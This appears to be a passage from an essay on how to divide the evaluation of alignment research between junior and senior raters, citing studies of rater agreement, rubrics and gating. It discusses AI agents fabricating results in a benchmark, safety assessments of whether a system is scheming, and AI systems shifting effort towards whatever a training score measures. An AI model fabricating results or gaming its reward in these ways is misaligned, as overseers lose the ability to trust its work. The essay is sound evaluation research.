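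### Predictions inside a judgment of importance

A rater who calls a piece of research important is partly making predictions. For the invented lie-detecting probe, these include whether it will work on lies that nobody told the model to tell, whether it will carry over to larger models, and whether a developer would use it. Suppose one rater puts these probabilities at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, each assuming the previous step succeeds. The chance that all three happen is 0.10. A rater who puts each probability 0.2 higher gets 0.29. Moderate disagreements about three facts, each of which someone can check later, can therefore look like a large disagreement about the probe's importance. The predictions leave out how much good a working detector would do compared with other uses of the money, and two raters could agree on every probability and still disagree about that.

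Experts don't seem to be good at these predictions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of methods from published papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 NLP researchers, 68% of whom had published on their assigned topic, and had five of them judge each of 45 pairs. The majority was right on 48.9% of pairs, about the same as chance.

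The experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but each expert's own vote counts towards that majority. Five people flipping coins would match their majority 69% of the time, so the experts agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance.

A version of GPT-4.1 that the team had trained on 6,000 older pairs was right on 64.4% of the same 45 pairs, or 29 pairs compared with the experts' 22. With so few pairs, the gap could shrink a lot in a larger sample. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, the system reached 77%, while models of the time without this training did no better than guessing. The experts spent only nine minutes on each pair and had no special training for the task.

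Sixteen college students in this study also checked the test pairs against the original papers and corrected mistakes, such as treating a higher score as better when it was worse. Other students then rechecked samples of 400, and the error rate they found fell from 11% in the first round to 2.5% in the fourth. The students were experienced at reading AI papers and lost money for mistakes. So people with little research experience could reliably record which method had won, even though published researchers couldn't predict it.

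Records of past experiments may help with prediction. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) used over 2,600 experimental records to test whether models could predict the effects of changes to how an AI system is trained or run. Giving a model knowledge drawn from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between its predicted ranking and the true one by 0.27. This could help more than switching models or letting the model reason for longer. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that small models trained on past outcomes matched or beat frontier models.

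A junior rater could collect such records for a senior one, for example by listing every published attempt to transfer a probe to a larger model and how it went. Nobody has tested whether this improves people's predictions, but the results for models make it worth trying.

### Learning taste from citations

Another approach is to treat taste as a single skill and train models on how the research community later responded to papers. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) start from the philosopher David Hume's view that a standard of taste can emerge from the joint verdict of qualified judges. They treat citations as that verdict and define a paper's potential impact as its expected total citations. They built 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other, and trained models to pick the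 more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

After training, their best model picked correctly 82.7% of the time, up from 69.7%. GPT-5.4 reached 81.6% without this training. The trained model did as well on papers published after its training data ended. It also improved on pairs of papers by the same authors, so the gain didn't come only from recognising famous names.

One objection to using citations is that they measure attention. Researchers cite a paper because it is important, but also because it is easy to build on, is on a fashionable topic, or makes a mistake that many people want to correct. Tong and colleagues tested their model on Altmetric scores, which count online attention to a paper, and it picked the higher-scoring paper 86.3% of the time. They see this as evidence that the model's judgment generalises, but a model that had only learned what attracts attention would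 also do well on this test.

A better test would use pairs in which the more cited paper is the less valuable one. Researchers could pair highly cited findings that later failed to replicate with less cited findings that replicated, and see which the model rates higher. This matters particularly in alignment research, where a result that persuades one developer not to deploy a dangerous system may be more valuable than a popular benchmark but get far fewer citations. The authors acknowledge that citations are an imperfect measure and that some influential papers are slow to collect them.

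### TASTE: ten safety researchers and 135 proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in August 2026, is the most relevant study for alignment research. It uses judgements collected directly from researchers to test whether AI models prefer the same safety research proposals as experienced people do.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The team had it read 93 proposals by human researchers, work out what questions might have prompted them, and write new proposals to answer those questions. After several rounds of selection, the team kept 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Each was for an empirical project that two fellows could do in four months.

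The ten raters came from MATS, a fellowship programme for AI safety research, and Constellation, a research centre. For each question:

1. Four of them separately scored the three proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (as good as a full-time safety researcher's), and said how confident they were.
2. They split into two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements.
3. Each rater gave revised scores.

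The team then checked how often a rater's preference between two proposals matched those of the two raters in the other pair, who had not been part of the discussion. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

The headline rise in agreement, from 53% to 68%, compares all preferences with only those that raters felt strongly about after discussion, about a fifth of the total. Discussion did not raise agreement across all preferences, but it may have helped raters recognise which of their opinions were well founded. Averaging the two partners' earlier scores reached only 57%. The 68% figure is based on just 58 comparisons, so its margin of error is at least 12 points either way.

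For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which a strongly confident rater had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. This left 92 pairs, on which the other raters agreed an estimated 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where one of the other raters had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. These are the clearest cases, so raters would agree less on proposals of similar quality. One researcher's preferences determine the answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, and another's for 27.

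Collecting the ratings took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the test.

Of 19 models released by August 2026, Claude Fable 5 agreed with the raters most often, on 60% of pairs. Kimi K3 scored 59% and Claude Opus 5 scored 51%. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so most of the models can't be distinguished from guessing. The models also judged alone, whereas the people had discussed the proposals with a colleague. Models did particularly badly when both proposals answered the same question, apparently because they favored the more direct answer even though the instructions said not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on pairs from different questions and 31% on the 18 pairs from the same question. Hiding the question raised its score on the same-question pairs to 47%.

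The raters had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. This is more than most junior raters have, but few people would call someone at the low end a senior researcher. The 77% therefore measures agreement among early-career researchers on clear cases. We don't know whether senior researchers would prefer the same proposals, or which proposals would lead to good research. Having five senior researchers score the same 50 proposals would be an easy way to answer the first question.

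### What the raters disagreed about

TASTE is the best available evidence on what goes into a judgment of taste, because the team recorded the discussions. Baig and colleagues sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause. The last column of the table is an assessment of what a junior rater could do about each cause before a senior rater sees the proposal.

| Main cause | Share | Could a junior rater's preparation remove it? |
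|---|---|---|
| One rater misread the proposal | 17% | Mostly, with a short summary that the proposal's author has approved |
| Both raters found the text confusing | 6% | Mostly, by asking the author to clarify it |
| One rater didn't know of relevant earlier work | 9% | Mostly, with a search |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% | No, but clearer instructions could |
| Different empirical expectations, such as whether a technique will generalise | 23% | Partly, with results from similar experiments |
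| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% | No |
| Other | 19% | Unknown |

The three causes that preparation could mostly remove add up to 32%. If every one of those disagreements became an agreement, the original 53% would rise to 68%. (That this matches the figure for confident raters is a coincidence.)

This is probably too optimistic. During discussion, raters should already have cleared up most misreadings and learned about papers they had missed, yet overall agreement with the other pair didn't rise. Many disagreements probably have more than one cause, so resolving the main one still leaves another. In one example, a rater preferred a simple first study of whether jailbreaks leave traces in a model, and said she hadn't seen relevant papers. Her partner thought the idea lacked novelty and cited research in favour of a different proposal. After the discussion,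 she scored the two proposals equally but still listed her original choice first, and he kept his order. Learning about the earlier research had brought her closer to his view, but they still disagreed about how much novelty matters.

Preparation could also raise agreement by leading raters to make the same mistakes. If one junior rater writes the summary that every senior rater reads, and leaves out an important paper, all of them will miss it. A trial could give some raters a prepared summary and others only the proposal, and include a few known precedents to see which group notices them.

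Different expectations, at 23%, are harder to remove. But if two raters disagree about whether a technique will generalise, they can write down their probabilities, and a small experiment may show who was closer. Different weights, at 21%, aren't mistakes. Suppose one proposal scores 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, and another scores 3 and 5. A rater who gives importance three quarters of the weight prefers the first, by 4.25 to 3.5, while a rater who weights the two equally prefers the second, by 4 to 3.5. A funder could end the disagreement by fixing the weights in advance, but that wouldn't show that either rater had been wrong.

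All of these percentages come from a language model, Fable 5, which summarised the transcripts, drew up categories from its summaries and assigned each disagreement to one of them. The paper doesn't report how often a human reader would have chosen the same category, and it can be hard to tell whether someone misread a proposal or had different expectations of it. Working out why two people disagreed is easier than judging who was right, so the model's 60% on the test itself doesn't discredit the breakdown. Two people could check whether the shares are roughly right by classifying 40 of the disagreements by hand, which would take a day or two.

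### Rating arguments when there is no experiment

Conceptual research, such as an argument that a certain kind of AI system would resist correction, has no results to predict. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that people can judge an argument even when they can't settle the question it concerns. For example, philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is true, but people on both sides accept that some objections to it are serious and others miss the point.

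The dataset contains 951 critiques of positions on topics including AI safety, decision theory and ethics. Experts rated most parts of each critique from 0 to 1:

- centrality, or how much the position depends on the point under attack;
- strength, or how far the attack on that point succeeds;
- correctness of the critique's claims;
- clarity;
- dead weight, or how much of the text has nothing to do with the criticism.

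They also marked whether the critique kept to one issue, and gave an overall rating. A short critique took about 5 to 15 minutes.

One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that all her beliefs are true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is wrong because the premise only reports a belief, and three experts rated the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, while Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique, that calling all her beliefs true already commits the speaker to her moral beliefs, received expert ratings of 0.95, 1 and 1.

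Splitting the rating didn't always help. One expert rated a critique of approval voting, an election method, 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another rated it 0.34 and 0.94. Multiplying each expert's two ratings gives similar results, 0.34 and 0.32, and both experts rated the critique 0.35 overall. They agreed on how much damage the critique did but divided it differently between centrality and strength. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product and advise against using either score on its own.

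For a conceptual paper, a junior rater could list the main objections, note whether the paper already answers them, and check the factual claims. A senior rater would then judge how much each objection weakens the paper. Cooper and colleagues didn't test this arrangement. One of them also supplied 946 of the 1,458 ratings, so the dataset largely reflects one person's judgment.

### Is taste more than its parts?

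There are good reasons to think taste can't be divided. In the approval-voting example, two people agree about the whole but disagree about its parts. The parts also affect one another's value. A new method is worth more if the problem is important, and a rough experiment may be fine for an unexplored question but useless for one that many careful studies have already addressed. Separate scores can't easily capture this. Experienced researchers may also respond to patterns they have never put into words, in which case nobody could write them into a rubric. And any list of criteria comes from work that people already recognise as good, so it may miss the merit of a new kind of research.

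If people can perceive research quality as a whole, though, their overall judgments ought to agree with one another or predict outcomes. So far they have done poorly on both. TASTE's raters agreed 53% of the time before discussion, and the NLP experts predicted results no better than chance. Si and colleagues found that scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases. A defender of taste can reply that these people were too inexperienced or too rushed to show it, and ten minutes per proposal is not much. But someone would then have to identify researchers who do have taste, by some means other than reputation, and show that their judgments agree or predict outcomes.

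There is also some evidence that rating criteria separately can capture information that an overall judgment loses. Baig and colleagues had five models compare each pair of proposals on importance, tractability and novelty separately. The models' importance scores correlated strongly with their own overall preferences (0.56 to 0.83) but only weakly with the researchers' (0.07 to 0.23). Their novelty scores correlated moderately with the researchers' preferences (0.36 to 0.51) but had little connection with the models' own. The novelty scores apparently captured something the researchers cared about, but they had almost no weight in the models' overall preferences. It's unclear whether the same is true of junior human raters, and all these correlations rest on the same 92 pairs.

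Much of the practical case for splitting holds whichever side of this argument is right. A senior rater can read a junior's summary, search results and list of similar experiments, and still give one overall verdict without scoring any parts. This can prevent misreadings and missed papers, which nobody thinks contribute to taste. The argument matters more if someone wants to replace the overall verdict with a formula. To test whether a formula would work, senior researchers could give both an overall score and separate scores to a few hundred proposals before they are carried out. If the overall score predicted the results better than any combination of the separate ones, taste would contain something that the parts leave out. At about 100 hours per project, this test would be expensive, but AI agents may soon run experiments cheaply enough to make it practical for at least some kinds of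 research.

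## How are the partial verdicts combined, and when must a senior rater step in?

Suppose a junior rater has marked 20 items on a paper, covering its code, statistics, citations and so on. To turn those marks into a verdict on the paper, the organiser can take a weighted sum, as rubric trees do. The organiser can also set gates and stop the paper if it fails any one of them, or ask a senior rater to read the marks and give an overall verdict. Each method goes wrong when the organiser relies on it alone.

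### Weighted sums, gates and overall verdicts

If the verdicts are combined as a weighted sum of 20 equal items, a paper that accidentally includes test data in its training set can fail one item, pass the other 19 and score 95%. A sound paper with two small faults, such as a missing software version and a wrong date in a citation, scores 90% and ranks below it. Giving the test-data item more weight helps only to a limited extent, because the weights must add up to 100%. If the pass mark is 70%, an item can fail a paper by itself only if it carries more than 30% of the weight, so at most three items can do so.

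Gates solve this problem, but they multiply the raters' mistakes. Suppose all 20 items are gates, and that a junior rater wrongly fails sound work on each of them 5% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, a sound paper gets through with probability

0.95²⁰ = 0.36

so the gates stop 64% of sound papers. If the mistakes all fall on the same few papers, perhaps because their instructions are confusing, the figure could be as low as 5%.

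A second junior rater could recheck each failed gate, so that a paper stops only if both raters fail it. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a given gate wrongly stops a sound paper drops to 0.25%, and the gates together stop only 4.9% of sound papers. But this also lets more bad papers through. If each rater catches a real flaw 80% of the time, both catch it only 64% of the time. It is safer to use few gates and to send a paper that fails one to a senior rater instead of rejecting it.

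A senior's overall verdict avoids both problems, since the senior can see that leaked test data is fatal and a wrong date is not. But two seniors can reach different verdicts from the same marks.

### How reviewers weigh the criteria

Reviewers have to convert a paper's strengths and weaknesses on very different criteria into a single measure of merit. In *Commensuration Bias in Peer Review*, the philosopher Carole Lee (2015) calls it commensuration bias when this conversion systematically puts some criteria ahead of others. She argues that this bias encourages harmful patterns in what journals publish and funders support. For example, journals that give most weight to striking findings publish few null results, which makes effects look larger than they are.

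Later work in computer science uses the term more narrowly, for the gap between how one reviewer weighs criteria and how the community does. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, measured this gap in 75,859 reviews from ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 4 on presentation, soundness and contribution, and gave an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Kitch and Shah estimated the overall rating that reviewers typically give for each combination of the three scores. Reviews differed from this typical rating by 0.9 points on average, and 1% differed by more than 3 points.

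Some of that average comes from rounding. A reviewer whose marks imply a 5 has to choose 4 or 6, and if the implied ratings are spread evenly, rounding alone produces an average gap of half a point.

Even small gaps can matter, because many papers are close to the line between acceptance and rejection. Kitch and Shah modelled a conference that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings. When they replaced each overall rating with the one reviewers typically give for the same three criterion scores, 16% of decisions changed. This figure shows how much the weighing of the criteria matters, but it isn't an error rate. They note that area chairs make the real decisions, and that a reviewer may have a good reason to depart from the typical rating, such as a flaw that none of the three criteria covers.

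The same data show that reviewers don't use a weighted sum to combine scores. One extra point on a criterion raised the typical overall rating by about 0.4 when the paper's other scores were 1 or 2, and by about 1.2 when they were 3 or 4. This makes sense, since better presentation does little for a paper whose results are wrong. A rubric that adds up its items gives the same credit in both cases.

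Prescribing how reviewers convert scores on separate criteria into an overall verdict has gone badly before. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia, 2018) describes a case at AAAI 2013, an AI conference whose chairs wanted to favour exciting but imperfect papers. Reviewers scored eight criteria from 1 to 6, and the chairs told them to give a "strong accept" to any paper with at least one 5 or 6 and no 1s. A clearly written paper that was below average in every other respect would have qualified, and many reviewers ignored the instructions.

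Noothigattu and his co-authors propose learning the conversion from the reviews instead. They look for a function f that turns criteria scores x into an overall rating, never lowers the rating when a score rises, and minimises the total distance from the ratings y that reviewers actually gave:

Σ |y − f(x)|

They chose absolute distances over squared ones and other alternatives because only absolute distances satisfied three conditions in their simplified setting, where every reviewer rates every paper and all reviewers agree on the criteria scores. First, if all reviewers give a paper the same overall rating, f must give it that rating too. Second, if one paper's sorted ratings are each at least as high as the corresponding ratings of another, f must not rank the first paper lower. Third, reviewers must not be able to pull f towards their own view by exaggerating.

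In that setting, f is the median rating. Say three reviewers give a paper 4, 6 and 7. The reviewer who gave the 7 could raise the mean from 5.7 to 6.7 by reporting a 10, but the median would stay at 6.

Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews from another AI conference, IJCAI 2017. The papers it selected overlapped by 79.2% with those the conference had accepted, so about a fifth would have been different. They think the new selection is better because it reflects the community's view, but nobody knows which papers deserved to get in. *No Agreement Without Loss* (Barceló, Duarte and colleagues, 2022) studies a drawback of the method, a trade-off between meeting some of the conditions and capturing what most reviewers agree on.

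There may be no neutral way to combine the criteria. Heesen (2022) argues in *The Necessity of Commensuration Bias in Grant Peer Review* that reviewers of grant proposals often can't avoid commensuration bias. The argument draws on social choice theory, which studies how to merge several rankings into one. A standard puzzle from that field shows the kind of difficulty involved. Suppose three proposals rank A, B, C on novelty, B, C, A on soundness, and C, A, B on importance. A beats B on two of the three criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Whichever proposal the funder picks, another one beats it on two criteria.

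A learned conversion can still help find verdicts that need a second look. If a senior's overall verdict is far from what seniors usually give for the same marks, an organiser can ask why. The senior may have noticed something that the form left out. According to Kitch and Shah, some conference chairs have already asked area chairs to pay closer attention to reviews with large gaps.

### Delaying the overall verdict

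In 2019, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed the mediating assessments protocol, a procedure for business decisions such as whether to buy a company. The decision-makers first choose a short list of things to assess. People then assess each one on the facts, without letting one answer influence another. The decision-makers wait until all the assessments are ready before forming an overall judgment. They can then use their intuition and don't have to follow a formula.

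The idea comes largely from research on job interviews, where an early impression can affect everything an interviewer notices afterwards. The procedure suits a split evaluation because the junior rater's marks become some of the assessments and the senior gives the verdict last. But success with interviews is only indirect evidence that it would improve judgments of research.

It is also possible that the final judgment adds nothing. *Allocation Schemes in Analytic Evaluation*, a set of slides on hiring and admissions by Wang, Baharav and colleagues, cites evidence that people who combine separate ratings in their heads are no more accurate than simple rules, and sometimes less. Employers can at least check a rule's predictions against how well the people they hired later performed. Most research has no comparable outcome data, so a developer would have little to fit a rule to except senior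 raters' own verdicts.

Their main question is whether each rater should assess whole applications or one attribute across many applications. In an experiment, online workers judged where numbers stood in a larger pool, using five bins. Those who saw 20 numbers were off by 0.84 bins on average, compared with 1.14 for those who saw five. This suggests that a junior rater who checks the data split in every paper would learn what a normal one looks like, though judging numbers is much simpler than reading code. But a rater who handles the whole paper can stop early. In a simulation where two attributes were strongly correlated, skipping the second for applications that did badly on the first saved a lot of work with little loss of accuracy. Each additional rater also needs time to understand the paper. A reasonable compromise might be for one junior rater to judge most of the items on a paper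 while a specialist junior checks a difficult item across all papers.

### Three gates for open research problems

In October 2026, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, published a benchmark that uses gates to evaluate new research. Ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to the rubrics and task instructions. Nine AI agents then attempted every project. A submission had to pass three gates:

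- Integrity: the paper's claims match the code and logs, and the agent fabricated nothing.
- Completeness: the agent handed in everything the task required.
- Sufficiency: the work achieves what the scientist asked for.

Each gate consists of many items, and in the strict version a submission must pass every item. GPT-6 Astra graded each item four times and took the majority verdict. None of the 135 submissions passed all three gates, and 114 failed the integrity gate.

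The benchmark grades every submission on all the gates, but applying the gates in a fixed order could save a lot of work. Of the 21 submissions that passed on integrity, only one was complete, and it wasn't sufficient. If senior raters had judged sufficiency only for submissions that passed the other gates, they would have read one paper instead of 135.

The results also depend on how strict the gates are. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of a gate's items, the number of GPT-6 Astra's own 15 submissions rated complete rose from one to eight, and the number rated sufficient rose from none to four. Some tolerance seems sensible for completeness, since a missing log file may be a clerical slip, but it is dangerous for integrity, because the one failed item might be a fabricated result.

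To check the grading, the scientists read anonymous submissions from three of the agents and wrote down their criticisms. The table shows how many of these the rubrics covered and how often the automated verdict on a covered criticism matched the scientist's. The percentages are averages over papers.

| Question to the scientist | Criticisms | Covered by the rubrics | Same verdict where covered |
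|---|---|---|---|
| Did the work meet the goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 97% | 80% |
| Is it near the original paper's quality and impact? | 73 | 89% | 69% |

Across all criticisms pooled together, the automated grading reproduced about 78% of those about weaknesses but only 48% of those about quality and impact. This supports using the rubrics to check conditions that a scientist has already stated and leaving judgments of scientific merit to experts, as Lee and colleagues recommend. But no submission passed all the gates, so we can't tell from this study how often the gates would stop good work.

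Consistent marks on individual items don't guarantee a consistent verdict. When Claude Opus 5.5 graded 52 submissions four times each, it gave an item the same mark every time in 93% to 95% of cases, slightly more often than GPT-6 Astra. But it gave the same overall grade every time for only 58% of submissions, compared with 87% for GPT-6 Astra. A single changed mark can change the result of a gate, so organisers should measure agreement between junior raters on the gates and the final verdict as well as on the items.

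### Errors that no item covers

Even if every part of a paper is correct, its conclusion may not follow. Suppose researchers train a model to be less sycophantic, or less inclined to tell users what they want to hear. They show that it now agrees with users' false statements half as often, and cite earlier work in which models that agreed with fewer false statements were more honest. They conclude that the training made the model more honest. The code runs, the statistics are right and the citation is accurate. But the training may have taught the model to disagree with everyone, including users who are right. No item on the list covers the experiment that would check this, so no rater marks the paper down for omitting it.

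Another common gap is between two experiments. A paper may show in one experiment that a training method changes an internal feature of small models, and in another that the same feature predicts honesty in large models. Neither experiment shows that the method makes any model more honest.

One of the scientists in Lee and colleagues' study found a subtler gap, which was that the paper being evaluated summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated its own method. The automated judge confidently passed the two rubric items on this point because the paper compared its method with several others. The scientist objected that these comparisons, though present, didn't explain why the method took the form it did.

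Junior raters could make these gaps easier to see by writing the paper's argument as a numbered list of steps, with the experiment or source that supports each one. A senior could then read only the list and check whether each step follows from those before it. Seniors could also turn the gaps they find into new items, such as "does the model still agree with users who are right?" Lee and colleagues suggest extending their rubrics in this way. But the new items shouldn't all become gates, since each extra gate stops more papers that are sound.

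### Two objections to putting the parts back together

Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections to splitting up the evaluation of alignment research. Both concern an overall safety assessment, which combines many pieces of research to estimate how likely a new AI system is to be scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own).

One objection is that some parts still lack clear answers, such as how well test results from a small model trained to scheme apply to a more capable model. Experts may disagree about this even after juniors have checked everything else, and getting it wrong can invalidate the whole assessment.

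Splitting may not improve the evaluation even when each part is easier to judge than the whole. Suppose a conclusion depends on five parts and raters judge each correctly 90% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, they get all five right only 59% of the time, so a senior rater who judged the whole correctly 70% of the time would do better. Splitting compares much better if someone can notice and correct a wrong verdict on a part before it affects the conclusion.

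The other objection is that the evidence is correlated. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer initially assigns a 50% probability to the system being a schemer. Ten papers each report one test, which an honest system passes 80% of the time and a scheming one 40% of the time. The system passes all ten. If the tests are independent, this result is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely for an honest system as for a scheming one, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%.

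Now suppose that there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, and that in this case a scheming system passes the tests as easily as an honest one. The probability of passing all ten is

- 0.8¹⁰ = 0.107 for an honest system
- 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.011 for a scheming one

The result is now only about ten times as likely for an honest system as for a scheming one, and the probability of scheming is 9.2%, over 90 times as high as before. Further papers of the same kind would hardly help, because five of them already bring the probability down to 11.4% and no number of them could bring it below 9.1%. A single experiment that tests the shared theory would help more.

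Junior raters who check these papers one at a time could pass all ten without making a mistake. They could record which theory, dataset, model and test each paper uses, so that a senior can see what the papers have in common. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that some correlations will be hard to spot, such as when AI agents share training data and weights or human reviewers share biases. They suggest borrowing methods from engineering safety, where analysts draw networks showing how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Relying on a few key papers would also simplify the problem, but reviewers would then have to trust whoever chose them.

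### When to send work to a senior rater

A workable division of labour combines the three rules. A few fatal flaws become gates, the other marks inform the verdict without deciding it, and a senior gives that verdict. One paper might go through these steps:

1. A junior rater works through the checklist and writes down the grounds for each mark, such as the command and its output or the passage in the cited paper.
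2. A second junior repeats only the gates, without seeing the first one's marks.
3. If any of the escalation rules below applies, a senior looks at the item in question.
4. A senior judges novelty, importance and whether the conclusion follows, then reads the junior report and gives an overall verdict.

With the written grounds, a senior can settle most disputes without redoing the check, and the two juniors can resolve many disagreements themselves, for example when one of them ran the wrong script.

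A senior should review every failed gate, because it can decide the paper's fate. A senior should also review any gate on which two juniors can't resolve a disagreement. If each junior is wrong on 5% of gates and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 9.5% of gates and both be wrong on 0.25%. With 20 gates, 86% of papers would have at least one disagreement, compared with 26% with three gates. This is another reason to use few gates, and to send the senior the disputed item instead of the whole paper. The rule also misses mistakes that both juniors make, such as trusting the same misleading error message.

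Low confidence is a less reliable signal. A rater who is unsure whether a source supports a claim should be able to pass the item to a senior rater without penalty. But the AI agents that reproduced papers were poor judges of their own accuracy, so an organiser should check whether a particular junior's doubts predict errors before relying on them.

Surprising results need a senior rater even if they pass every check. Suppose the checks pass every true result and catch 80% of false ones. An ordinary claim that was 80% likely to be true before the checks is 95% likely after passing them, but a surprising claim that was 10% likely is still only 36% likely. Juniors may not know which results are surprising, so a senior could write down the range of results they expect for each kind of experiment. The junior then only has to check whether a result falls outside that range.

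### Finding the mistakes that nobody reports

Escalation rules catch only the problems that somebody notices. If a junior confidently passes a broken paper, no rule sends it to a senior. To find such cases, seniors have to fully re-evaluate a random sample of all papers without seeing the junior reports.

A small sample gives weak evidence. If juniors miss a serious flaw in 10% of papers, re-evaluating ten papers has a 65% chance of turning up at least one miss. If it turns up none, the true rate could still be as high as 26% (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). After 100 re-evaluations without a miss, that upper end falls to about 3%. An organiser should therefore add up the results over many batches and treat the first few with caution.

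Items with known answers provide evidence faster than random re-evaluations. An organiser can plant a leaked test question or an invented reference in a paper and check whether the junior finds it. If a junior finds 34 of 40 planted flaws, the estimated detection rate is 85%, plus or minus 11 percentage points. Some items should be sound, or a rater who fails everything would look excellent. The planted flaws also need to resemble real ones. Random re-evaluations can reveal kinds of mistake that nobody thought to plant, so organisers need both methods.

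### Does the junior report anchor the senior?

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number or opinion one sees. A senior who reads "data split: passed" may never open the script. Suppose juniors have missed a flaw in 100 papers, and seniors would notice it in 50 without a report but in only 30 after reading that the item had passed. Seniors would then miss 20 more flaws because of the report, and their apparent agreement with the juniors would make the juniors look more accurate than they were.

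None of the comparisons of junior and senior reviewers described earlier measured this effect. Some influence is desirable, because a senior should change their mind when a junior has found a real error. The danger is that the senior accepts a mark without looking at the reasons for it, which is probably more likely when the senior is in a hurry.

In the fourth step above, the senior writes down separate judgments about novelty, importance and the argument, then reads the junior's grounds and marks, and only then gives an overall verdict. Reaching that verdict before opening the report would be a more obvious remedy, but it conflicts with the advice to delay the overall verdict until all the assessments are in. The organiser can compare the senior's notes from before and after reading the report to see how much it changed the senior's judgments.

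An experiment would also be easy to run. An organiser could plant the same flaw in several papers, give half the seniors a report that wrongly passes the item and the other half a report that leaves it blank, and count how many in each group find the flaw.

### A time budget

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 100 papers need evaluating and that a senior takes six hours to evaluate one in full, or 600 hours in total. With the split, juniors spend eight hours on each paper, six for the first rater and two for the second. A senior spends 1.5 hours on each, re-evaluates ten in full, and handles 15 escalations of two hours:

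| Task | Senior hours | Junior hours |
|---|---|---|
| Checks, 100 × 8 | 0 | 800 |
| Judgments and overall verdict, 100 × 1.5 | 150 | 0 |
| Full re-evaluations, 10 × 6 | 60 | 0 |
| Escalations, 15 × 2 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 240 | 800 |

The split requires 800 junior hours but saves 360 senior hours, so the same seniors could evaluate 2.5 times as many papers. At $150 per senior hour, it also saves money if a junior hour costs less than $67.50.

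The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | Senior hours without the split | With the split | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 240 | 360 |
| 30 escalations instead of 15 | 600 | 270 | 330 |
| 20 re-evaluations instead of 10 | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| The senior spends 3 hours on each paper, not 1.5 | 600 | 390 | 210 |
| A full evaluation takes 3 hours, not 6 | 300 | 210 | 90 |

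The time saved depends mostly on how much longer a full evaluation takes than a senior's evaluation with a junior report. Escalations affect it much less. Even if false alarms sent 64 papers to a senior for two hours each, the split would still save 262 hours. A badly calibrated gate therefore does less harm when it triggers a second look than when it rejects the paper.

The budget leaves out the time needed to set up the scheme. If seniors spend 40 hours writing the checklists and half an hour per paper training and supervising juniors, the saving falls from 360 hours to 270.

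An organiser can measure how long a full evaluation takes before hiring anyone, but the 1.5 hours for a senior working from junior reports is a guess until seniors have tried it. This estimate depends on seniors trusting the reports enough not to repeat the checks, and on their being able to judge a paper's importance without working through its data themselves. If the time rises to 5.1 hours per paper, the split saves nothing. Timing seniors on the first 20 papers would show whether the scheme is worth continuing, provided that some of those papers contain planted flaws to detect seniors who are fast because they accept reports without reading them.

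## What happens when an AI system is trained on the split-up score?

An evaluation that works on human papers can fail as a reward signal for an AI system. Human authors get a few verdicts a year and adapt to them slowly, whereas an AI system in training may get thousands and can find ways of scoring well that no human author has tried.

### Effort moves to what the score measures

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employer can measure only some parts of a job. If a school pays teachers for test results, for example, teachers have a reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out. Stronger rewards for the measured part can make the work worse overall, and a fixed wage may be better.

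A small model shows how large the shift can be. Suppose that an AI system divides one unit of effort, such as computing time, between the checkable parts of a paper (x) and the parts that need judgment (y), so that x + y = 1. Its reward is

a√x + b√y

The square roots mean that each extra bit of effort on the same part adds less. The reward is highest when a little more effort would add the same amount to either part:

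a / (2√x) = b / (2√y), so x / y = (a / b)²

With equal weights, the effort splits evenly. If the checkable parts have three times the weight, x / y is 9, so they get 90% of the effort.

The weights in this model measure how much the score rises when the work improves, which may differ from the weights written in the rubric. Suppose the rubric gives equal weight to the junior raters' checks and a senior rater's rating of importance, but the senior's rating responds only a third as strongly to real improvements as the checks do. In that case, 90% of the effort still goes to the checks.

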